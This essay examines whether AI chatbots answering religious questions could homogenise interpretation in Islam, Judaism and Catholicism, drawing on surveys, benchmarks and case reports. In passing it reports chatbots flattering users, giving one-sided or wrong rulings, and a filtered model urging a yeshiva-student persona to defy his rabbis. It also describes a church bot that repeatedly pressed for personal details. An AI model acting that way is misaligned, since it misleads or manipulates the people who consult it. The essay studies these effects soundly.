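# Could AI religious advisers freeze interpretation? The feedback loop between believers, clergy and language models

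## How religious interpretation changes, and the claim that AI could freeze it

Religious interpretation means deciding what a sacred text or inherited law asks of people in circumstances its writers never faced. In Islam, Judaism and Catholicism, trained muftis, rabbis, priests and bishops have mostly done this work. Some believers now take their questions to an AI chatbot first. *AI has 'revolutionised' Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (Imran, 2025) describes one of them, Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds. Khan finds ChatGPT quicker than a human scholar and in most cases asks it because he does "not want to pester a shaikh or an imam". ChatGPT has registered that he is a Sunni of the Hanafi school, one of the established traditions of Islamic legal reasoning, and fits its answers to that school.

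The worry is about millions of people consulting the same handful of models about religion, since one person doing so changes little. Ahmet Dag, a philosopher of religion at Bursa Uludag University, warned in TRT World's *Will Artificial Intelligence reshape how we practice religion?* that AI-written commentary on scripture could produce a "rigid, dogmatic, and overly authoritative structure". He attributed this to "the algorithmic nature of AI", which does not explain much. A more specific version of the worry is that the rigidity would come from a feedback loop, in which a model's answers change what people believe and write, and the next model learns from what they write. Whether such a loop could freeze interpretation depends on how interpretation normally changes.

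### How interpretation changes in three traditions

Islam, Judaism and Catholicism differ a good deal in who may decide what, but interpretation in all three changes largely for the same reasons. People ask new questions, qualified people disagree about the answers, and local religious figures have to apply those answers to particular people.

A Muslim who is unsure what religious law requires can ask a mufti, a jurist qualified to answer. The mufti's reply is a fatwa, an opinion that, unlike a court judgment, does not bind the person who asked. Most muftis reason within a school of law (*madhhab*). Sunni Islam has four main ones, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and Shia Islam has its own. The Sunni schools share the Qur'an and the hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, but they weigh evidence differently and so reach different results. One small difference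 is that some schools recommend an extra supplication, the *qunut*, in the dawn prayer and others do not, as the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo notes in *যে ৫ কারণে এআই থেকে পাওয়া ‘মাসআলা’ গ্রহণ করা যাবে না*, a list of five reasons not to accept rulings from AI. Jurists call such differences *ikhtilaf* and accept them as legitimate. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, describes them as an expected and often productive outcome of principled interpretation. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) cites the thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, who held that a jurist must know the legitimate differences to rule in a balanced way.

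When the sources and his school of law leave a question open, a sufficiently learned jurist may reason from the sources to his own ruling, a practice called *ijtihad*. New questions call for it, and whether Muslims may consult AI about religion is one that no classical jurist faced. Dar al-Ifta, the Egyptian state's fatwa body, ruled that Muslims may not rely independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Qur'an, as Middle East AI News reported in *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation*. In *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, Siddiqi (2026), an imam, allowed its use for questions of Islamic law, provided that Muslims treat it as a research tool and not as a mufti. Rabbani, in *Can I Rely on ChatGPT for Islamic Guidance?*, allowed it for getting oriented in a topic but not for rulings or spiritual guidance. A Fatwa Center whose advice appeared on the Uzbek site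 Darakchi opposed using AI for religious matters at all. The four answers agree that a chatbot is no mufti but differ on how much use to permit, and rulings in this tradition begin in roughly this way.

Rulings also change with the circumstances they apply to. According to Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, a fatwa has to fit the social and cultural setting of the community it addresses. Sometimes it also has to fit the person. Prothom Alo retells a hadith in which the Prophet allowed an old man to kiss his wife while fasting but refused a young man who asked to do the same.

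Jewish law, *halakhah*, also relies on people bringing questions to scholars. A person asks a local rabbi, and a rabbi who wants a more authoritative opinion asks a *posek*, a scholar whose rulings other rabbis follow. A rabbi writing in The Jerusalem Post recalled that on one of his first days as an assistant in Los Angeles, he and his senior, Steven Weil, spent half an hour agreeing on an answer for a congregant. Weil then suggested that they call a posek before giving it. A posek's written answer is called a responsum, and collections of responsa go back more than a thousand years.

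Scholars have occasionally condensed the accumulated law into a code. Joseph Karo's *Shulchan Aruch*, published in 1565, became the standard one, together with Moses Isserles's notes on where the practice of Ashkenazi Jews (those of central and eastern Europe) differed. Interpretation continued because people kept asking about things Karo had never seen, such as electricity. Twentieth-century rabbis who agreed that one should not switch on a light on the Sabbath disagreed about why. Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz held that closing a circuit is a form of building, which is forbidden on that day, but Shlomo Zalman Auerbach rejected the argument. The reason matters as much as the result because rabbis have to apply it to hearing aids and other new devices.

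In Jewish law (halakhah), too, a ruling depends on who is asking. In *AI Paskening Halacha* ("paskening" means ruling), Raskin writes that a rabbi must know the sources, the details of the question, and how to apply the law to this situation and this person's level of observance. He doubts that AI can assess the person asking. Rabbis answering readers at Yeshiva.co make a related distinction between information about halakhah and *p'sak*, an actual ruling.

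Catholicism is more centralised. The pope and the bishops hold the magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, and some of their teachings carry more weight than others. The Church regards a small number of solemnly defined doctrines as irreversible, but later teaching can develop much of the rest. Until 2018 the Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, allowed the death penalty in rare cases; Pope Francis then revised it to call the penalty inadmissible. Popes, like muftis, also respond to new questions. *The Economist*, in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026), reported that Pope Leo XIV argued in his first encyclical, a papal letter to the Church, that technology takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance and use it.

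A parish priest cannot change doctrine, but he does judge how it applies to each person, considering how freely they acted, how much they understood and what they could realistically do next. Much local variation comes from this pastoral judgement. A chatbot cannot stop a pope from writing an encyclical, but it could take questions away from priests, and so from the bishops and theologians who learn from priests what people are struggling with.

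### What a chatbot does with a religious question

ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, programs that developers train on very large amounts of text. During training, the program receives a passage and predicts the next word or fragment of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually follows a little more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the program can continue almost any text, and when the text is a question, the continuation reads like an answer. Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies religion and AI, told Scientific American that a chatbot is "just a correlation machine". That is a fair description of this stage of training but an incomplete one of what the largest models can do. Still, as she suggests, a model's answers depend on what people have written and how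 often they have written it. A model is therefore much more likely to repeat a position that fills thousands of web pages than one that sits in an unscanned manuscript.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called "post-training", and improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. One common form is preference training. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers that the second program scores highly. This makes chatbots more helpful but can also lead them to flatter users. Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, a chatbot for Muslims, complains in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* that models are often "sycophantic and focus on the user, not their community". Preference training may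 also affect how a model treats disagreement. A rater in a hurry might well prefer one clear reply to a summary of four schools' views that ends with advice to see a mufti, though this is a guess.

Some religious chatbots use retrieval: they first search a chosen library for relevant passages, and a language model then writes the answer from them. One such system, Usul.ai, draws on large open collections of Islamic texts, and a researcher at the Leibniz-Zentrum Moderner Orient put the same three contested questions to it and to general chatbots. Magisterium AI similarly uses a curated library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship. Readers can check the sources, and a rare text in the library has some chance of shaping the answer even when another opinion is more common on the web. But the answers depend on what somebody chose to put in the library, and a new question, the kind that changes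 interpretation, may have no passage to retrieve. Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot works only from fatwas that scholars have already verified. According to *IslamicLegalBench*, it connects the user to a living scholar when a question goes beyond them.

### The claim in four links

The claim that AI could freeze interpretation joins four claims, each of which could be true without the rest:

1. Asked a question on which qualified authorities disagree, a model gives one answer, usually the one most common in the text it learned from.
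2. Believers adopt that answer.
3. Believers consult local authorities less, and those authorities, with fewer questions in front of them, issue fewer rulings.
4. Later models learn from the record that results, in which the common answer has become more common and new rulings are scarcer.

The next models then start from the narrower record, and the sequence repeats.

A model may not give a single answer. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi who rules on Jewish law for Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Israelis, complained to Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that AI will present every opinion and people will do whatever is easiest. He said he would never lay out the opposing views and leave the choice to the person asking. But if a rabbi gives one answer, as a mufti often does too, the variety comes from there being thousands of them, each of whom may answer differently. A model would differ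 from them by giving everybody the same answer. Even a list of options can contain only one verdict. A writer in J. The Jewish News of Northern California put a Sabbath question to a model and got four "halachic routes", of which three were ways of making the act permissible and the fourth was to consult an Orthodox rabbi.

Believers may also read an answer without adopting it. Nica, a 28-year-old Filipina Anglican, uses ChatGPT almost daily although her pastor wants her to stop, but she described it in the Taipei Times (2025) as "an added layer" alongside the spiritual mentors she and her husband have. The person whose question Rabbani answered asks ChatGPT often but doubts its answers. However, in two studies of 695 Americans, Zheng and colleagues (*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, 2026) tested the common assumption that religious people resist AI in moral matters and found the opposite.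 That removes one reason to doubt that believers will adopt AI's answers, though they may welcome advice without taking it.

It is harder to tell whether clergy are losing questions to chatbots. OpenAI maintains that people use AI to deepen their faith, "not to replace it", as Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* reported. OpenAI has an interest in that being true, and its analysis does not cover whether the conversations send anyone back to a church, as RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week* (2026) pointed out. Some of the questions that chatbots now receive would never have reached clergy. Scientific American expects religious chatbots to attract questions that people are too ashamed to ask a priest, an imam or a rabbi. A mufti who spends less time on routine questions might also spend more on new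 ones, in which case people would consult muftis less but muftis would not make fewer rulings.

Developers choose what their models learn from, and old rulings remain in the record when new ones become scarce. In places, the record is growing. Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, has robots in Rome scanning ancient books and manuscripts that scholars have long struggled to make accessible.

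The loop needs all four links. If the first three hold but later models do not learn from a narrowed record, belief shifts once, possibly in a large and unwelcome way, but the shift does not reinforce itself. As a rough illustration, if each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding and the links were independent, the whole chain would have about a 24 per cent chance (0.7⁴). The joint figure should be somewhat higher because the links are not quite independent. For example, people who trust a chatbot's answer have less reason to ask an imam as well. A yes-or-no probability also leaves out the likelier case, in which several links hold weakly.

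### Three outcomes that people run together

If the loop ran in full, belief would become more uniform, local authority would weaken, and interpretation would develop more slowly. These are at least three separate effects, and each can occur without the others. People who worry about AI and religion often treat them as one fear, perhaps because one mechanism could produce them all.

Whether beliefs are becoming more uniform depends on which group of believers is being considered. Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese government minister, warns in *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* of a "flattening" of beliefs by mainstream models. But Ahmad points out that Sunni, Shia, Sufi and Salafi communities are already developing their own chatbots, which could keep the communities different from one another while the members of each grow more alike.

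AI can weaken rabbis' authority while increasing variety within their community, and this seems to be happening among Haredim. Malki, a 21-year-old who left an insular Hasidic community, told Spiriton that she grew up in a world with "only one answer" and that AI gave her room to think outside it. Shomrim, the Israeli news organisation that published Spiriton's report, also tested a model on a computer with a strict religious filter. The model encouraged one user posing as a yeshiva student to rely less on his community, and another to enlist in the army against his rabbis' instructions. Haredim who followed such advice would differ more from one another but, as a group, less from other Israelis.

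Authority can also move upwards. The United Arab Emirates' Fatwa Council runs a chatbot that, according to Ahmad, answers common questions from a fixed, authoritative collection. If believers adopted it, the council would gain influence at the expense of neighbourhood imams.

Development could stall without uniformity. Suppose each Sunni school relied on a retrieval-based system with a closed library of its own classical works. In a hundred years the schools would still disagree about the dawn prayer, and none would have a considered answer to any question that had arisen since. Development could also speed up as authority weakens. Singler describes "religious improvisation" among people who talk intensely with chatbots and with like-minded seekers, some of whom have formed loosely organised new faiths. Kadous fears a milder version, in which believers drift towards "more individualised"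 practice. A jurist might deny that any of this counts as interpretation, since no qualified reasoning supports it, but belief and practice would still be changing.

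## Who asks AI religious questions, and which systems answer

The feedback loop depends on many believers asking a small number of systems religious questions. The available figures on this measure different things, and most come from organisations with an interest in the result.

### How many people ask

The Economist reported in August 2026 that religious queries made up roughly 5 per cent of a public set of chatbot conversations. It attributed the estimate to CEFE AI, the Consortium for the Evaluation of Faith and Ethics in AI, whose members come from Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities. The consortium's publications make the estimate hard to interpret.

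CEFE AI draws its questions from WildChat, a collection of chats that researchers gathered by giving people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep their conversations. CEFE-AI (2026) puts WildChat's size at about 850,000 conversations. The Economist wrote of millions, so either the magazine was imprecise or the estimate rests on other data.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) describes how the consortium searched WildChat for everyday moral questions to which religion might be relevant, such as whether friends may lie to each other. A program extracted about 1.2 million question-like passages from the chats, and a language model kept roughly 4,500 of them, under 0.4 per cent. The model was instructed to discard anything openly religious, with "What Bible verses discuss stewardship?" given as an example, so the results cannot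 show what share of the questions were religious, and the paper does not give a figure.

The 5 per cent may instead come from a looser count. David Wingate, who leads CEFE AI's academic work, said in a podcast whose transcript Sinai and Synapses published that five to seven per cent of the questions his group looked at were "quests for personal guidance". CEFE AI's examples include "I feel lost in life; what should I do?", which someone might ask without wanting religious advice. If The Economist used this figure, it probably overstates how many queries are religious. Wingate and colleagues also acknowledge that WildChat's users are unrepresentative. People who know that researchers will keep their chats may not ask their most embarrassing questions.

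ChatGPT receives more than 70 million questions about religion a week, according to an OpenAI count reported by RELEVANT. These are probably well below 5 per cent of all messages, because a 5 per cent share would mean ChatGPT receives only about 1.4 billion messages a week, which is implausibly few for a service with hundreds of millions of weekly users. It is hard to tell from this count how many people ask about religion or why, since it could include a pupil checking the date of the Reformation as well as a woman deciding whether to leave her church.

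The evidence that believers are switching to chatbots from other sources is weaker. Koru (2026), in *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?*, plotted Google Trends data for the Turkish phrase *caiz mi* ("is it permitted?"). Searches for it rose from the mid-2000s and began to fall in the 2020s. Koru suspects that the traffic is going to chatbots but calls this "my guess". Google Trends measures how popular a search is relative to other searches, so it cannot show where people went instead. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, so any fall before then had another cause. Koru also mentions the appeal of YouTube clerics, and a decline in religious observance would reduce such searches too. Chatbots probably account for some of the fall, but the chart does not show how much.

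People also searched for answers about shellfish, organ and hair transplants, particular banks, housing projects and cryptocurrency. They compared answers from several websites, only one of which belonged to the Diyanet, Turkey's state religious authority. If people are now taking such questions to chatbots, many are switching from Google, and they may have stopped asking the local imam fifteen years ago.

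Surveying believers directly would give better evidence of who asks AI religious questions. Wingate and colleagues surveyed 1,125 Americans, but they asked whether people would expect an answer to a given question to mention things like God, prayer or a pastor, not whether they put such questions to AI. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders from Britain's six major faiths for an article that Asia Times republished. They wrote that growing numbers of people seem to be turning to chatbots for spiritual guidance, but that there are no official statistics. According to Republika's *Kemenag* (2026), Indonesia's religion ministry has the impression that "AI ustaz" (an ustaz is a Muslim religious teacher) are popular with the young, though it does not think they can replace scholars.

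### Who controls the systems

Three kinds of organisation run the systems that answer religious questions: AI companies with general-purpose chatbots, independent developers of religious bots, and religious institutions or states. Whoever runs a system can decide which texts it draws on and whether it mentions that other believers disagree. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* summarises Mabille's argument that state-sponsored models in particular may impose a single framework of interpretation.

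For Islamic chatbots, Ahmad proposes a finer classification with five parts:

- Governance: whether a state, a company or a grassroots project runs the system.
- Scope: what it covers, from the Qur'an alone to general guidance.
- Authority posture: whether it offers education, with disclaimers, or something close to a fatwa.
- Technical grounding: whether it retrieves passages from a library, uses a model with extra training on chosen texts, or passes questions to an outside model whose workings are hidden.
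- Sectarian encoding: the tradition it follows, such as Sunni, Shia, Salafi or Sufi.

SheikhGPT acts as a virtual scholar and gives fatwa-like answers on a wide range of topics, with little information about its sources. WisQu serves Shia Muslims and draws on Shia law.

The classification also helps to show how control is split between a bot's developer and the company that trained its model. QuranGPT is limited to the Qur'an, but Ahmad lists it as running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and MyQuran.online also uses an OpenAI model. The developer chooses the bot's instructions and perhaps a library, but OpenAI has already decided how to train the underlying model. Counting each religious bot as an alternative to ChatGPT therefore exaggerates the variety available.

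ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are general-purpose chatbots that no religious body controls. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents that set out how those companies want their models to behave. They suspect that the models' tendency to leave religion out of personal advice emerged from training without anyone choosing it. HUMAIN Chat, a general chatbot with Saudi state backing, is not specifically a religious service, but its developers trained its model on Arabic and Islamic texts and intend it to reflect Islamic values.

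Most religious chatbots have no official approval, according to Fenton and Shannahan. Justin AI belongs to Catholic Answers, a conservative advocacy group in California. When it launched in 2024 as "Father Justin", its avatar wore a priest's clothes and offered users absolution. After Catholics complained about its answers, including an alleged claim that a baby could be baptised with Gatorade, Catholic Answers turned it into a "lay theologian".

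Despite its name, Magisterium AI belongs to a startup, Longbeard, not the Vatican. Longbeard's founder, Matthew Harvey Sanders, says the aim is "radical fidelity to the magisterium of the church". The company first adapted commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, but Sanders came to believe that a company cannot properly align a model someone else has trained, and that a Catholic AI has to be trained from scratch on Catholic documents. That would give Longbeard control of both the model and its document library, which few religious developers have, but the answers would still not carry the Church's teaching authority.

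In Dubai, the government's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, a chat service that answered a fixed set of common questions (*ifta* is the issuing of fatwas). With a fixed set, officials can check every answer in advance, but unanticipated questions go unanswered.

The Saudi authorities put mobile fatwa robots inside the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca. The robots give guidance in several languages and connect pilgrims to scholars by video call. Much of the other AI at the mosque is unrelated to rulings. In Okezone's *Umat Islam Diajak Manfaatkan AI untuk Ibadah Agar Tak Tertinggal Merespons Teknologi* (2026), Muhammad Rofiq Muzakkir, an official of the Indonesian movement Muhammadiyah, described services there that give directions, report crowding and deliver Qur'ans and drinking water. Any future figure for pilgrims "using AI" could therefore include people who never asked a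 religious question.

Muhammadiyah, Indonesia's second-largest Islamic organisation, launched its own chatbot, ChatHPT, in November 2026. HPT stands for Himpunan Putusan Tarjih, the movement's collected rulings, which its scholars reach through collective *ijtihad*. According to Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah*, the system is retrieval-based and cites the original documents in its answers. The library holds 928 pages of rulings and fatwas, 1,222 pages on the principles of Islamic law, and 2,302 pages about people, institutions and terms. Views from the Shafi'i, Hanafi or other schools appear only where a Muhammadiyah fatwa mentions them.

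In Ahmad's scheme, ChatHPT covers law and follows one movement's tradition. It fits none of his three kinds of governance well, because a mass religious movement is not a state, a company or a grassroots software project. Muhammadiyah's chairman, Haedar Nashir, stressed that the chatbot's answers are not official fatwas and that only the movement's council and national conference can issue those. But many users are not registered members, and many of those first encounter Muhammadiyah's approach through the chatbot. Ismail Fahmi, who proposed the project, sees a chance to recruit them.

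Nahdlatul Ulama, Muhammadiyah's larger rival, had taken a stricter line in 2023. Its scholars ruled that Muslims may not put religious questions to systems like ChatGPT because the answers vary and nobody can vouch for them, as Okezone's *Hukum Tanya Agama ke AI, Ini Keputusan dan Penjelasan Munas NU* (2026) reported. They also ruled that Muslims may help improve such systems, and that doing so could even be a collective duty. ChatHPT is arguably the kind of improvement the ruling permits, although its users are still doing something close to what it forbids. A third body, the Indonesian Ulama Council, may also get its own system. *MUI Gandeng UI Kembangkan “MUI GPT”, AI Islam Disiapkan Demi Kemaslahatan Umat* (Setiawan, 2026) reports that a University of Indonesia professor has proposed a "MUI GPT" to answer questions about the council's fatwas.

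Churches also run chatbots, some mainly for recruitment. Fenton asked "Apostle Stephen", the chatbot of the Nigerian-founded Redeemed Christian Church of God, about the church's congregations in Coventry. It repeatedly asked for his name, email address and phone number before it would help, then led him through a prayer for salvation and asked for his details again.

### The Sikh case

The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which Fenton and Shannahan describe as Sikhism's governing body, issued a worldwide ban on generative AI that depicts the Sikh gurus and scriptures. They found only one other official intervention among the faiths they studied, the Vatican's Rome Call of 2020, which sought ethical commitments from technology companies. They seem to have missed Nahdlatul Ulama's ruling.

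KhalsaGPT, a chatbot about Sikhism, has since stopped active work. Its makers launched it in 2023 as an experimental, text-only educational tool. They told Fenton and Shannahan that they had become worried about "inaccurate or inappropriate answers on sensitive religious matters". They said they had sold no accounts or new access for about two years, though the website might still be online. They also said they fully respect the SGPC and had never meant to disobey it.

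The makers said they withdrew the bot because it was unreliable, and the ban on depicting gurus and scriptures may not cover a program that answers questions in text, so the ban may not have ended the project. The SGPC's authority may instead have discouraged the makers from reviving it, since they say they would do so only with guidance from recognised Sikh institutions. Sikhs can still ask ChatGPT religious questions, and its makers have no similar obligation to defer to the SGPC.

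### Which systems get most of the questions

Few services publish figures for use, and those that exist come mostly from the makers.

| Service | Who runs it | Reported use | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Over 70 million religion questions a week | OpenAI |
| Magisterium AI | Longbeard | Millions of users in 190 countries | Its founder, quoted in The Economist |
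| Justin AI | Catholic Answers | "Tens of thousands" of questions a day | Unattributed in Asia Times, probably the maker |
| Text with Jesus | An independent app | Thousands of paying subscribers | Dawn's *People of faith divided as AI enters religion* (2025), unattributed |
| ChatHPT | Muhammadiyah | About 13,000 questions in a three-month trial; 50,756 a day after launch | Evidently Muhammadiyah |

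ChatHPT's second number reflects launch publicity and may not last. Worship was the most common topic, at 16.2 per cent of questions. Topics such as digital transactions, marriage and smoking had much smaller shares.

General-purpose chatbots, especially ChatGPT, almost certainly answer most of the religious questions that people put to AI. ChatGPT's ten million a day is at least a hundred times what Justin AI reportedly gets. Magisterium AI is harder to compare because Longbeard counts its users, not their questions. If three million people each asked it two questions a week, it would receive six million a week, less than a tenth of ChatGPT's total. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) cites StatCounter data from 2025 that gave OpenAI's GPT models about 77 per cent of the worldwide market among people who go directly to an AI provider. That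 figure covers every subject, and believers might choose differently from other users, but they would have to choose very differently to put another system ahead of ChatGPT.

The gap is probably smaller for questions that change what somebody does. OpenAI's total may include many questions asked for homework or out of curiosity, whereas a person who registers for ChatHPT to ask about the number of prayer cycles quite likely intends to pray. An official service could also matter far more within a single community than its worldwide share suggests.

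## How a language model turns a disputed question into one answer

ChatGPT probably answers most of the religious questions that people put to AI, so how it handles disagreement among jurists matters a good deal. A model can get the law wrong, for example by crediting the Maliki school with a ruling that no Maliki jurist holds. It can also report one school's ruling correctly and leave the questioner unaware that other schools rule differently. The feedback loop depends more on these one-sided answers than on errors. Checking a book will expose an error, but it will confirm a one-sided answer, because some jurists do hold that ruling.

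### Joining prayers in the rain

Muslims pray five times a day, and each prayer has its own span of time. Joining two prayers means performing them one after the other in the time of one, noon with afternoon or sunset with night. Someone who walks to the mosque for the sunset prayer on a rainy evening may not want to return for the night prayer. The four Sunni schools disagree about whether rain is reason enough to join the two prayers.

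| School | Noon with afternoon | Sunset with night |
|---|---|---|
| Hanafi | No | No |
| Maliki | No | Yes |
| Hanbali | No | Yes |
| Shafi'i | Yes | Yes |

Prothom Alo gives these positions and cites fatwa 3489 of Jordan's fatwa department. The fatwa service of An-Najah National University (2020), a Palestinian university, gives the same four and adds that Hanafis allow joining prayers only for pilgrims at Arafat and Muzdalifa during the hajj. Scholars also disagree within schools. In another answer, the university notes that some Hanafis side with the Shafi'is, and that some Hanbalis and Shafi'is let people join prayers at home. According to IslamOnline's *Combining prayers during rain*, Shafi'is require rain at the start of both prayers, whereas Malikis also accept expected rain.

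The disagreement starts with two versions of a report from Ibn Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, that the Prophet once joined both pairs of prayers. Jordan's fatwa board, in *Conditions for Combining two Prayers because of the Rain* (2009), quotes a version in which he did so without fear or travel, which leaves rain as a possible reason. Prothom Alo quotes a version in which there was no fear or rain, and Ibn Abbas explained that the Prophet wanted to spare his community hardship. A jurist has to decide how to treat the two wordings before ruling on whether rain permits combining prayers.

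Omar Amer, a master's student in Islamic law at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali, put this question and 29 others to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard, then compared the answers with established sources. The other questions ranged from divorce to cryptocurrency and organ donation. His master's thesis has useful examples of how chatbots go wrong, but 30 questions are too few to establish how often they do. The models are also old, since Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024.

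When asked about joining prayers because of rain, a model replied that Muslims may join them only when travelling or in a state of *hadana*. Hadana is the family-law term for the custody and care of children and has nothing to do with prayer. The answer matches no school, since three accept rain as a reason and the Hanafis do not accept ordinary travel. It is simply wrong, and would be even if all the schools agreed.

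When Amer asked about the *qunut*, the extra supplication in the dawn prayer, one model called it an illegitimate innovation that invalidates the prayer. The Malikis and Shafi'is recommend it, the Hanafis and Hanbalis do not prescribe it at dawn, and none of the four schools holds that it invalidates the prayer. The model gave only one side of the disagreement, and in a harsher form than that side's own jurists do.

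A third answer counts against the theory that models repeat the most common view, because it presented a minority position as settled. In Islamic law, breastfeeding creates a kinship that bars marriage, and Amer asked about the breastfeeding of adults. The model answered that it was permissible, with conditions that have no basis in the law. Most scholars regard the one case in the hadith as a special exception, though the Prophet's wife Aisha and a few later jurists disagreed.

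### Which texts a model learns from

The usual explanation for single answers begins with the training data. Some schools have far more text online than others, and a few large fatwa websites account for much of it. These sites handle disagreement differently. In *Joining prayers because of rain*, Muhammad Salih al-Munajjid, the founder of one of them, permits joining the sunset and night prayers "according to the more correct of the two scholarly opinions", without saying who holds the other. Islamweb's *Combining the Jumu‘ah and ‘Asr prayers due to rain* instead quotes a Hanbali authority against joining the daytime prayers and a Shafi'i authority in favour. A model that learned mostly from pages like Islamweb's might well list the schools, while one that learned from pages like al-Munajjid's would tend to give a verdict.

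*IslamicLegalBench* warns that fatwa collections from a single source could create a "legal monoculture" that erases the diversity of Islamic law. The warning concerns datasets for building religious chatbots, but it applies equally to a general model whose training text on a subject comes mostly from two or three websites. Classical works could balance these sources, but a researcher at the Leibniz-Zentrum Moderner Orient argues that too few digitised Arabic texts exist for models to train on.

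The best measurement of an imbalance between schools comes from Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025), in *Sacred or Synthetic?*, who built a test called FiqhQA (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence). They took 120 questions, mostly about worship, from an encyclopaedia of law published in Kuwait, wrote out each Sunni school's answer and put everything into Arabic and English. This gives 960 items (120 × 4 × 2). They then asked six models for the ruling of a named school:

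| Model | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% |
| Fanar | 37% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 6% |
| Allam | 24% | 9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% | 7% |

In English, GPT-4o was fully correct on 56 per cent of Hanafi questions but only 37 per cent of Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that the web holds more Hanafi material, and name IslamQA.org, which is not Al-Munajjid's similarly named site, as a likely source. Gemini had nearly as large a gap, at 50 per cent for Hanafi questions and 34 per cent for Maliki ones, although they write that it did not show the same disparity.

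Models may also have scored better on Hanafi questions partly because the answer key was cleaner, since the researchers knew that school best and corrected several Hanafi entries. Fanar, a model built in Qatar for Arabic and English, counts against this explanation because it got 35 per cent of the Hanafi questions right and 42 per cent of the Shafi'i ones. In Arabic, the gap between schools almost vanished for GPT-4o, whose scores ranged from 26 per cent (Maliki) to 30 per cent (Hanafi). Both results would make reasonable sense if English-language web pages lean Hanafi, but the researchers did not count the pages.

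Even so, the test shows only that GPT-4o did better on questions about one school. Every question named a school, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would give the Hanafi ruling to somebody who hadn't named one.

### From several probable answers to one

Unequal training data does not by itself produce a single answer. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software around it picks one. Suppose that on a disputed question these probabilities work out at 60 per cent for an answer permitting the act, 32 per cent for one permitting it with conditions and 8 per cent for one forbidding it. If the software picked words in proportion to their probabilities, a thousand people asking the question would get the three answers in about those shares.

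Developers often make the picking less random, since proportionate picking also produces more nonsense. One setting, the temperature (T), raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100 per cent. At T = 0.5, the shares in the example become 77, 22 and 1. Another setting, top-p, keeps the likeliest options until they add up to a chosen total and discards the rest. With the total at 90 per cent, the view that forbids the act disappears, and the other two rise to 65 and 35. Real models apply these settings word by word, not opinion by opinion, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show how a modest majority view can come to dominate the answers without anyone having chosen that result.

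*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that most of the uniformity in language models' answers was present before preference training. The study compared versions of two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, from successive stages of post-training. Each version answered 100 open-ended questions, none of them chosen for religion, 50 times each, and the study measured how similar in meaning the 50 answers to each question were. The answers were already very alike after instruction tuning, the first stage, in which a model learns from example requests and replies. Preference training gets much of the blame for this uniformity, and hurried raters who like one fluent answer could plausibly contribute to it, but preference training and the reinforcement learning that followed made the answers only slightly more alike.

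To test whether instruction tuning creates the uniformity or only reveals it, Fortier and colleagues tuned a raw model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples that they controlled. Thirty of these taught it to write metaphors, but none covered the five topics they meant to test, such as time and hope. The tuned model still had a favourite comparison for most topics. Adding one example of the model's existing favourite raised the share of answers using it to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It adopted an implausible metaphor only after five to seven copies were added. Untuned models also converged when given a suitable prompt.

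If religious answers behave like metaphors, adding a few examples of neglected opinions late in training would do little to make a model express those opinions. A developer would have to add many examples, or add them earlier. The comparison is doubtful, though, because a Hanafi ruling is much less strange than the sandwich metaphor, and a question of law has recognised answers, unlike a request for a metaphor. The largest model in the study also has 70 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems. Fortier and colleagues found, in a preliminary analysis, that frequency in the training text alone did not predict which answer a model settled on. This finding and Amer's breastfeeding example suggest that a model does not always settle on the most common view.

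### One institution's library

Developers of religious chatbots often use retrieval to prevent fabrication. *Using AI for Islamic Jurisprudence Questions* (Shahzad, Ashraf and Salama, 2026) starts from the problem that general models learn from vast amounts of unfiltered internet data. Retrieval can reduce errors but does not eliminate them. *IslamicLegalBench* cites a study of American legal research tools in which Lexis+ AI, which uses retrieval, was accurate 65 per cent of the time and fabricated material 17 per cent of the time, compared with 49 and 43 per cent for GPT-4 without retrieval. Another retrieval-based tool, from Westlaw, was accurate 42 per cent of the time and fabricated material 33 per cent of the time.

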